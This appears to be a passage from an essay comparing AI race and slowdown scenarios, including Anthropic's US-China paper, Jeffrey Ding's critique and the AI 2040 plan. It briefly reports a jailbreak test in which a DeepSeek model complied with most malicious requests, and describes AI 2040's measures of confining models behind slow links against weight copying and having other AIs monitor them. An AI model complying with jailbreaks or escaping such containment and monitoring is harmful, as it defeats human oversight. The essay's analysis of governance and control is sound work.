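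A close race can undermine safety because companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. In one American government test with a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China will go best while the United States is well ahead.

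A national lead doesn't necessarily give any company time to slow down. If three American companies are within three months of one another, none of them can pause for longer than that without losing first place, even if China is two years behind. The government would have to slow all three. Even with a longer lead, a country may be unwilling to slow down. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States rejects China's concessions because it is winning.

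In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, questions seven of the paper's assumptions. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and says people have been calling it two years away since at least 2017. Ding's research found that electricity took decades to transform armies, whereas Anthropic expects them to use new AI capabilities within weeks. He also argues that the choice between American leadership and worldwide repression is a false one.

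Ding's argument about slow adoption is stronger than his mockery of the forecasts. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled is evidence of change inside the laboratories, but it is little help in predicting how fast an army can retrain its officers.

Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily improves safety, and cites Armstrong's race model. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and the model's result on the size of the lead supports Anthropic's position. Ding is more convincing when he warns that stricter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate, particularly on devices for verifying what chips are doing. Anthropic wants both the controls and talks with China, but the controls may lead China to refuse some of those talks.

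### Governments make the choice

In *AI 2040*, two governments make the decisive choice, rather than a company. Several shocks like the release of Mythos convince an American president that the race is out of control, and China accepts the chip agreement because it is losing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the story is written so that America makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The scenario therefore tests whether a wise American policy could work against self-interested opponents, but it cannot test whether the United States would adopt such a policy, because it assumes that from the start.

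Because companies have to publish their research, trailing ones catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at models about as able as the best human experts. They confine these models to data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. If it is solved, then around 2040 people give trusted AIs control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected governments continue to set policy.

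Even with the slowdown, world output grows by about 85 per cent in a single year in the early 2030s. By 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone else lives on a public dividend. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if the plan goes ahead. Since the chance that anyone adopts something like it is 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that the world follows this route and avoids catastrophe is only 4 to 17 per cent.

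Many early readers admired the detail more than the plan. One person who helped produce the website told the AI Futures Project that they had seen better plans, but none written up so thoroughly. Another reader wanted to pause for more than 25 years and use the time to raise human intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that smarter people might just race faster. A third reader thought that regulating AI research without stopping it would barely reduce the risk of extinction.

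The most damaging criticism is political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that the story depends on leaders accepting by 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable, although most politicians treat them as separate subjects. Another reader, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, suspected that much of the piece was too strange to persuade policymakers. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so the AI Futures Project can reach powerful people. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good policy was worth recommending even if the audience would probably not listen.

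### Where each story finds the time

| Story | Leader's motives | Length of the lead | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Wants to win and believes its own quick fixes | Two months, then three | Shares control and backs the race |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Ambitious, but frightened by the evidence | Two months, lost, then slowly rebuilt | Merges rivals into the leader and sabotages China |
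| *Success without dignity* | Moderately careful | A long one is unnecessary | Useful, but no treaty is needed |
| Anthropic's first scenario | More careful when China is far behind | 12 to 24 months for the country | Restricts China's access to chips and models |
| *AI 2040* | Matters less, because companies must obey the law | Shrinks as rivals catch up | Negotiates and enforces the slowdown |

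Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both want more time for safety. Anthropic would extend the leader's advantage, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would give it up, because no company or country can dominate the others with only a small lead. *AI 2040* relies on inspections to stop these closely matched competitors from racing.

The choice between them depends partly on how long alignment takes. If three months of work were enough, as in the slowdown ending, a company with a modest lead might manage without a treaty. Kokotajlo expects the work to take a few years even with a billion trustworthy AI researchers. If he is right, a two-year national lead might be too short, and a company a month or two ahead of its rivals would not have enough time on its own.
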